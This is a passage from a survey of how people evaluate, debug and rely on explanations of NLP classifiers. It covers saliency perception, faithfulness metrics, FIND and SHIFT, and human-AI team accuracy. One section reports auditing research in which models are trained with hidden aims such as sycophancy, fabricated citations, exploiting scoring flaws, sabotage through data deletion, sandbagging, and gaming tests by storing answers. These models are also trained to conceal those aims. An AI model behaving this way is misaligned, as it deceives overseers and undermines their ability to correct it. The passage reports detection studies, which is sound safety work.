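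The effect of word length also appeared in a German study with a fact-checking task and in a third study that used real scores from integrated gradients. The other effects were less consistent. Sentiment, for example, mattered only in the first study.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) coloured the words of Wikipedia sentences either at random or by Shapley-based scores. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two words as a unit. A dark word that did not form a phrase with its neighbour could make the neighbour seem less important. The pattern differed with Shapley-based scores, so a designer cannot simply correct for it with a fixed rule.

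In Schuff and colleagues' third study, a bar chart above the words removed the effect of word length because every bar had the same width. The researchers also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors. This removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way, and neither display fixed most of the other problems. These errors can bias comparisons of explanation methods. If two methods are equally faithful, the one that highlights longer or more emotional words may get better ratings.

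### What an evaluator cannot see

People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, but not its faithfulness. Even someone who reads every highlight correctly can judge only whether it makes sense as a reason for the label, because the highlight does not show what happened inside the model.

LIME's success at helping people guess labels illustrates the problem. On texts that the networks had labelled wrongly, LIME scored 0.64 on both datasets, and a few words were usually enough to convince people of the wrong label. The score would be the same whether LIME had found the words that misled the network or words that suit the label but had little effect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that a convincing explanation of an error can help a developer find a weakness and write new training examples. But the developer has to know that the label is wrong, and an end user who doesn't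 know this may be persuaded to accept it.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and reject a faithful explanation because the model's reason was bad. In the newsgroup example, evaluators who expected words about religion might have marked LIME down for listing "Posting" and given a higher score to a method that hid the model's reliance on that word.

Higher ratings also don't show that an explanation is useful. In Hase and Bansal's text experiments, a one-point increase in rating was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the accuracy of people's predictions, so there may be no relationship. Crowd workers' ratings favoured AXPLR's recomputed weights, but these ratings have the same limitation because they measure only plausibility.

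People may also misjudge how well they understand a model. In the doctoral thesis *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, Schuff (2024) developed a questionnaire with six statements, such as "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions." The thesis reports that how well people feel they can predict a system can differ from how well they actually can. Schuff recommends measuring both, because even a mistaken feeling may affect how people use the system.

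A simulatability test is harder to pass with persuasion alone, because it checks people's predictions against the model's output. But it doesn't measure faithfulness either. People can fail to predict a model's output even when the explanation is perfectly faithful, as with Arora and colleagues' linear classifier.

### Automatic tests of faithfulness

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the text and running the model again, without asking people anything. The two usual measures for highlighted words are:

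comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score of the full text − score of the highlighted words alone

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's prediction depends on the words it selects, and a sufficiency close to zero or below, because those words alone are enough for the prediction. In the sausage review, "hot sausages" does well on both measures. Removing the phrase lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.2, so its comprehensiveness is 0.5. The phrase on its own scores 0.4, so its sufficiency is −0.1.

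"Better" ranks even higher on sufficiency, since a review containing only that word would score 1.1. But the full sentence also contains "nothing", which cancels the effect of "better". The test is misleading because it measures how the classifier treats a different text.

*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) reviews other problems with automatic measures. Both measures can fluctuate considerably during training after the model's accuracy has settled. Automatic scores also depend heavily on the model, so explanations of different classifiers are hard to compare. Explanations written by people do not necessarily score well, so agreement with them cannot be used to measure faithfulness.

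Many benchmarks nevertheless measure how much an explanation overlaps with words or sentences that people have marked. This overlap is a measure of plausibility, but not always a good one. Schuff examined question-answering systems that also select sentences to support their answers. For these systems, the standard overlap score correlated poorly with how well people performed when using them. Two new scores, which measure how closely a system's answer depends on the sentences it selected, correlated much more strongly with people's performance.

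Automatic measures can also give high scores to poor explanations. In 2021, Arora and colleagues wrote that people could easily game many of these measures and that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that any of them correlated with a human measure of explanation quality. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites more encouraging evidence that one kind of score agrees with people's judgements of usefulness. To compute it, the paper trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs from its highlighted words. This assumes that highlights add no information beyond the text, but the choice of words can itself reveal the label. For example, if a method highlighted the full stop in every positive review and the first word in every negative one, the second model could predict the labels from highlights that explain nothing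 about the first model's outputs.

### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. The models either predict another model's outputs, as the participants in a simulatability study do, or rate the explanations.

Poché and colleagues found earlier that simulated readers often solve the task themselves, and this also holds for feature attributions and written reasons. Three of the four language models they tested gained a little from explanations, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with them. Explicitly telling the simulated reader to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. In one test with the labels dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed academic terms such as "Professor" as evidence against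 it. Average accuracy was 71.2% with both methods.

Three of the simulated readers gave the same prediction about 85% of the time. This agreement is not evidence that they resemble people, because they may all be taking the same shortcut. Explanations made the clearest difference when the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers tested only fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better.

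A few studies have directly compared language models with people as raters of explanations. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Mistral and people classify irises using LIME, similar examples or no explanation, and then rate the help they had received. They concluded that language models could assess explanations on subjective measures but were not ready to replace people. The task used four measurements of each flower, so the results are weak evidence about explanations of text.

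*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three language models' ratings of self-explanations with those of participants in a user study. The highest correlations with people were 0.507 for trustworthiness, from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.498 for coherence, from GPT-OSS-120B, but neither was statistically significant. The published significance levels imply only about 12 data points per comparison, so the study can't distinguish moderate agreement from none. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely with each other on trustworthiness, at 0.862, but a Gemma model agreed with neither, so a researcher who had used only the first two could reasonably have thought the ratings were reliable.

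How closely a language model's scores match human ratings can depend on which people do the rating, a problem for evaluating both summaries and explanations. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the language model's scores did. Making the language model 64 times larger did not close the gap.

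Plausible explanations can mislead language models as well as people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. It kept the answers the same and changed only the accompanying explanations. Plausible explanations swayed the judges, although the size of the effect varied. A judge that reads only the explanation has no more access to the original model's computation than a person does.

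Asking the judge to explain its ratings doesn't solve this. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed more with people, but none of those studies checked whether the reasoning was faithful. A language model can still be useful for screening many explanations for clarity, provided someone has compared its ratings with those of the intended readers. If those readers are physicians, a high correlation with crowd workers' ratings is not enough.

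## People as debuggers of models

Debugging is a stricter test of an explanation than an evaluator's opinion, because people use the explanation to change the model and researchers can measure the model before and after. In their 2021 survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define a bug as anything in training or prediction that leads a model to give wrong outputs or learn associations that cause errors. For example, a review classifier has a bug if it treats the name of one restaurant chain as a sign of a negative review.

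### Explain, collect feedback, update

The survey describes debugging as a loop in which a program shows people an explanation, they give feedback on it, and the developer uses the feedback to update the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran this loop on a classifier of newsgroup posts. In each of three rounds, crowd workers looked at LIME explanations of ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which did better on new text after each round.

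Developers can use feedback in several ways:

| Way to update the model | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights directly | People adjust a bar chart of the word weights in a simple email classifier | Works only if people can read the weights |
| Change the training data | Delete misleading words, correct labels or add examples | Requires retraining |
| Change the training process | Train a network to attend to the words that people marked | May suit only some kinds of model |

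Six of the 15 studies in the survey asked people which words were relevant. One asked for reasons, for example that "dumb" directly before a hateful word should make both words count for more. Reasons give the model more information but take more skill to provide. Thirteen studies included text classifiers, only two used pretrained language models, and all used English.

### Why a good correction can make the model worse

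Suppose a shallow classifier gives "cheap" a weight of −0.6. In the review "Cheap and cheerful", the other words add 0.4, so the total is −0.2 and the classifier wrongly labels the review negative. A person debugging the model sees this weight in the explanation and removes "cheap" from the model. The score rises to 0.4, and the classifier correctly labels the review positive.

But the change also adds 0.6 to the score of every other review that contains "cheap". A complaint that scored −0.5 now scores 0.1, so the model labels it positive. If most reviews with "cheap" are complaints, the correction may cause more errors than it fixes, and the person debugging the model has seen only the error that was fixed.

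Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, used human participants and simulations to study what happens when people interactively edit the features of a sentiment classifier. On average, the edits did not improve the classifier, and they could make it worse on new texts because they fitted the examples at hand too closely.

Most studies in the survey showed people only local explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the model's overall results after each change and letting people undo it. Another option is to ask for feedback on the whole model.

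### Switching off learned features

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues took this second approach in *FIND*. Their convolutional networks had 30 learned features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. The method works as follows:

1. For each feature, run relevance propagation on every training text to find the phrase that produced the feature's value.
2. Put these phrases in a word cloud, with the phrases that gave the highest values in the largest type.
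3. Ask ten crowd workers which label the cloud fits, with "it could be either" as an option.
4. If the majority does not choose the label that the network uses the feature to support, switch the feature off.
5. Keep the filters as they are and retrain the last layer on the original training data.

The network normally calculates its label probabilities as softmax(Wf + b). Here f is the list of feature values, W holds a weight for each feature and label, b holds a constant for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. FIND adds a mask Q:

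p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Q has the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the number in the same position in Q. Every number in Q starts at 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. Setting a column of Q to 0 removes one feature from the score of every label.

Suppose a review contains praise, which gives one feature a value of 1, and the name of the restaurant chain, which gives another a value of 3. The weights for "positive" are 1 and −0.5, those for "negative" are −1 and 0.5, and the constants are zero. The scores are −0.5 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative", so the probability of "positive" is 27%. With the chain-name feature switched off, the scores are 1 and −1 and the probability is 88%. The feature is switched off for every review, including those the debugger has never seen.

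### Can people recognise a useful feature?

The researchers first tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on just 500 Yelp reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews, so that some features would be poor. Workers' answers gave each feature a score for how well its cloud fitted the way the network used it. The researchers then switched off features according to their rank and measured macro-F1, averaged over three networks:

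| Features switched off | Yelp, two labels | Amazon, four product types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Top and middle ten | 0.599 | 0.556 |

Removing the features that people rated highly reduced performance the most, so the ratings were informative. The evidence that removing poor features helps is much weaker. The gain on Yelp was 0.011, while the standard deviation across the three networks was about 0.04. On Amazon, even the bottom ten features contributed a little.

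The method worked less well on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. On Yelp, removing the middle ten features lowered macro-F1 from 0.799 to 0.785, while removing the top ten lowered it only to 0.798. The researchers suspect their word clouds described these features inaccurately. If so, workers could judge the clouds sensibly and still switch off the wrong features.

### Gender bias in two classifiers

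The next experiment used networks that decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse. The training data had a gender imbalance in each occupation, so such classifiers often mislabel female surgeons and male nurses. Workers were to ignore gender when choosing a label for each word cloud. The researchers measured bias with two gaps, one for false positives and one for false negatives:

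gap = |error rate overall − error rate for texts about men| + |error rate overall − error rate for texts about women|

They used the same measures for networks that detect abusive language. The training data for this task led networks to treat harmless texts about women as abusive.

| Task and who chose the features | Features removed | Macro-F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
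| Occupations: original network | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Occupations: crowd | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Occupations: one annotator | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive language: original network | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive language: crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive language: one annotator | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The crowd's choices greatly reduced bias in the occupation networks, with little loss of performance. But some of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which contain evidence of both occupation and gender. Most workers had correctly said that these phrases were relevant to the occupation. The researchers then asked one annotator to remove every feature whose main phrases contained a gender word, which reduced the bias further.

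On the first abusive-language dataset, the crowd's choices made the bias worse. Again, many of the features the crowd kept combined the two signals, as in "these girls are terrible". The network may have relied more on these features after 12 others were removed. The annotator's stricter rule reduced both gaps on this dataset but lowered macro-F1 by 0.04. On the second abusive-language dataset, the rule reduced the false-negative gap but left the false-positive gap about the same.

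Using more workers would probably not have prevented this failure, because they were asked which label a word cloud fitted, and a phrase can fit "abusive" while making the network biased against women. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey later cited gender bias in abusive-language detection as an example of an obvious fault that FIND handled well. The results support that claim only for the stricter rule, which someone devised after seeing how the crowd's choices had failed.

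### Transfer to new kinds of text

A feature that is useful on the training data can be harmful elsewhere. To test this, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They removed the headers that had misled the classifier in the LIME example, but the networks still learned to associate names such as Keith and Gregg with atheism.

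Based on the crowd's answers, the researchers switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. This is good evidence that people can remove shortcuts, and it shows why a successful repair may look like a mistake when tested on the original kind of text.

The effect was much smaller for networks trained on reviews of clothes, because most of their features were relevant to begin with. The crowd's answers led to the removal of six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews. Macro-F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothes and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music, a gain that was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

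### The same kind of repair in a transformer

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to Pythia-70M, a small transformer with about 70 million parameters. It also used biographies, but of professors and nurses. The problem was harder because every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels did not show whether the classifier should learn occupation or gender.

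Their method, SHIFT, uses features from sparse autoencoders. A program uses gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and keeps the features with the largest effects. This left 67 features. A person examined the texts that activated each feature most and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 irrelevant to occupation. One, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers then set all 55 to zero.

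They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the predicted label matches the one that gender alone would suggest. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Agreement with gender | Correct in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
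| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed by a person | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A person choosing features without gender labels did at least as well as selection that used the labels. After retraining on the same one-sided data, the classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers also tried having a person select neurons, but gave up because almost none made sense.

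SHIFT uses the same basic repair as FIND. People look at text that activates a feature, decide whether the feature is relevant to the task, and switch it off if it isn't. The main difference is how the debugger gets the features. FIND showed people all 30 features just before the last layer, while SHIFT searches the whole network, where each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as its input activations have dimensions. SHIFT also replaces FIND's ten crowd workers per feature with someone who inspects each feature closely.

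The two methods' results are not directly comparable. FIND's networks lost a little accuracy because they were tested on biographies much like the training data, where gender helped them predict occupation. Pythia's accuracy rose because half of its test biographies did not follow the usual link between gender and occupation. SHIFT's finer features may also make it easier to remove information about gender without removing information about occupation, but nobody ran both methods on the same model.

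In Marks and colleagues' model, the autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variation in activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for the subject, which recovered some of the missing features. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. After retraining, the advantage shrank to half a percentage point (89.5% compared with 89.0%).

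Another improvement is to show people fewer features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects features with a sparse regression. It reports accuracy similar to SHIFT's on the biographies, using fewer features and much less computing time.

### Looking for a fault that someone planted

In the biography experiments, anyone who saw a feature for "she" or "her" would know what to do with it, but someone debugging a large language model may not know what kind of fault to expect. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group, or an AI agent, has to find it.

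*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such game in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. These games are hard to repeat with people, because a team that knows the answer cannot play again, but researchers can restart agents as often as they like.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested an AI agent on the same game. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal features, and it found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They found the internal tools and the training data search essential to winning. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on others.

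Later exercises gave less support to internal tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret without revealing it. The secret could be a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender, as in the model with the hidden assumption about women described earlier. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Sparse-autoencoder features and words read from intermediate layers generally helped the smaller model more than the trained model's replies alone. Methods that only changed how the conversation began or whose turn the trained model wrote worked better, succeeding more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret.

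A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that point. Cywiński and colleagues report that in an earlier draft, they trained the model only on conversations about the secret. This left strong traces in its activations, so internal methods did unrealistically well on the secret word. The advantage disappeared when they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations.

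### What internal tools added in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to compare tools. They took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and planted 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each fault in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to teach the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

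The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This criterion is generous, since a debugger would still have to check the other nine.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
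|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
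| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped most on models that had learned their fault from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average across five such tools. With the stronger training, the internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and strongly discouraged from confessing, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

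Sheshadri and colleagues modelled their document training on the earlier game, and models trained this way were easier to audit. This may partly explain why internal tools helped Anthropic's earlier agent so much. A tool that works on one planted fault may not work on a fault that arose in another way, and nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those of future models.

An internal tool can help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed it towards regulation and government, so it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. However, two of the prompting methods with a helper each succeeded in 15.

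Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. Another model wrote programs that passed their tests by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder gave the agent a strong clue, features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also neglected useful tools, and never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

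Some tools produced false evidence. Models whose activations had been altered to make them more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these reports. A developer who believed such a report might try to fix a fault that did not exist.

### Labour, judgement and the move to AI agents

With ten workers for each of 30 features, FIND needs 300 judgements per network. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so it would need 7,680. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested that switching off whole attention heads would be more efficient for such models, but a head may do several useful things besides the one that needs repair. Even one of their own filters could detect several patterns, some useful and some harmful.

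Ranking features by their effect, as SHIFT does, makes the work manageable. But the ranking depends on the texts used to produce it, so the debugger may never see a feature that matters only in rare cases. None of the studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey measured the total cost of producing explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model, so it is hard to tell when debugging is better value than labelling more examples.

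According to the survey, people's feedback also tends to concentrate on the few features that surprise them most. Lay people are poor at adjusting numerical weights but better at judging whether something is relevant, which may be why SHIFT and FIND require only that judgment. The person still needs to know the subject, and a doctor's time, for example, costs far more than a crowd worker's.

AI agents can take over much of the searching, but people still have to check what the agents find. An agent in Anthropic's 2025 project tested models through hundreds of conversations and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests and concluded that people were still better than agents at detecting them. Internal methods looked promising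 only after the game, when the researchers already knew which of the ten models were underperforming.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how a person and an automated agent work together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests. A researcher who did not know which models were which used these transcripts to identify all five correctly within two hours.

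The agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the averages didn't make it clear because even the two ordinary models often behaved oddly. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so a person might not find the evidence as easily in a model that had been.

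These audits cover only part of a debugger's job, since none of them included repairing the model. In SHIFT, once the researchers had found the gender features, they knew what to switch off. But an agent that learns through conversation that a model flatters its users can describe the fault accurately without knowing which features, if any, a developer should remove.

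## People as end users who rely on a model's output

Unlike people who debug a model, end users have to work with it as it is. If a bank uses a model to read loan applications and recommend whether to lend, the loan officer is an end user because she decides with the model's help and can overrule it. The applicant is also an end user, although he usually learns only the result. He can accept it, contest it or change something before he applies again. An explanation that helps one may be useless to the other.

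### When a person and a model do better than the model alone

Two rates measure how appropriately the loan officer relies on the model. Let p be the share of correct recommendations she accepts, and q the share of wrong ones she accepts. Ideally, p is 1 and q is 0. A high q means overreliance, and a low p means underreliance.

Researchers usually define trust as a willingness to rely on someone or something, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, measures trust and reliance separately. People may follow bad advice because they trust the system too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

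If there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. For a model that is right with probability a, this means:

team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay 85% of the time.

| Loan officer | p | q | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the recommendation only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 82.5% |
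| Sees a persuasive explanation | 0.96 | 0.84 | 84.0% |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 85.0% |
| Sees an explanation that exposes errors | 0.96 | 0.40 | 90.6% |

The team beats the model only if the officer overrules more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Correct recommendations are 5.7 times as common as wrong ones, so she has to overrule wrong ones at more than 5.7 times the rate she overrules correct ones. If she overrules 5% of the correct recommendations, she has to overrule more than 28% of the wrong ones. If she overrules more than about 18% of the correct ones, the team can't beat the model even if she catches every error.

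The persuasive explanation raises both p and q, and team accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. An experiment that compared the first two rows would correctly show that the explanation helped, but the bank would do even better using the model alone. As p and q both approach 1, the team's accuracy approaches the model's 85%. A persuasive explanation can therefore also make a good team worse. If an officer who scores 90.6% is persuaded to accept 84% of the model's errors, her score falls to 84.0%.

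### Highlights compared with confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved people's decisions in eight earlier studies, but in every study the model alone did better than people working with it. On a nutrition task, for example, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the model and its explanations, while the model alone scored 75%.

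The researchers therefore designed experiments in which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Each worker labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. For the reviews, workers earned a bonus if they exceeded 90%, so copying the model would not earn it.

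Everyone who got help saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews was either highlights from LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher, and for the LSAT was a short written argument. The explanation covered either the model's first choice or its first two choices. A third version, called adaptive, added the second choice only when the model's confidence was low.

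Every kind of human-model team beat both the people alone and the model alone. On beer reviews, unassisted workers scored 82%. Those who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted label scored 88%. No type of explanation, including those written by people, was significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

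In tasks using beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's first choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But with book reviews, people who saw explanations did somewhat better when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's errors on this task without help, so Bansal and colleagues think those who saw explanations may have learned to rely on the model less.

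Confidence was a hard baseline to beat. On both review tasks, seven of the model's eight errors were among the 25 reviews about which it was less confident, so a worker who took more care over those reviews would have been checking most of the errors. Adaptive explanations made people agree with the model less often when it was unsure, but the effect was too small to raise accuracy significantly. Some workers said that highlights helped them read faster, a benefit that accuracy does not measure.

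### When the person is better than the model

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, whether that was the person or the AI.

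The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the studies used the same interface and the same model accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
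| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones has little basis for judging the AI's labels, so many of the labels they reject are correct.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. These findings are averages across experiments that varied greatly, and there were too few experiments to test whether explanations help with particular tasks or kinds of AI. The experiments also ended in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about explanations written by current language models.

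### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked. In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They agreed with it in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They said explanations, sources and contradictions affected how much they relied on it.

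The researchers then tested these features on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw replies from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had produced these replies with existing AI systems. Some replies included an explanation, some had links to three sources, and some had both. Participants could open the links but could not search for themselves, and nobody told them whether an answer was right.

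The values in the last column below are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that people would still accept right and wrong answers at the same rates if Theta were right 85% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted (p) | Wrong answers accepted (q) | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy if Theta were right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 60% |
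| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 69% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 67% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 71% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Yet if Theta were usually right, explanations alone would lead to slightly higher average accuracy than sources alone, because the extra right answers people accepted would outweigh the extra wrong ones. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when overreliance increases. All four figures in the last column are well below 85% because people rejected at least a fifth of the right answers. They would probably reject fewer from an assistant they had found reliable.

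The questions were deliberately hard. In a pilot, fewer than half of people answered each one correctly, which probably explains why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they had no sources. The sources were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so opening one could reveal the error. Opening a source would not reveal an error that the source itself had caused.

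Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't open a single link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so part of this difference may not be due to the sources.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions were unplanned and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference. None of the right answers came with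 a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

### A case where written explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with LSAT questions. In each puzzle, people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

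A second study of puzzles divided 100 students into five groups. Students without help scored 24.6%. Those who saw the answers of a model that was right 60% of the time scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Written explanations, heatmaps and probabilities made no significant difference.

The LSAT study had 80 students in four groups, and ChatGPT-5 gave the right answer to six of the ten questions. These questions have more than two options, so a student who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. The third column therefore counts only the errors that students replaced with the right answer.

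| What students saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

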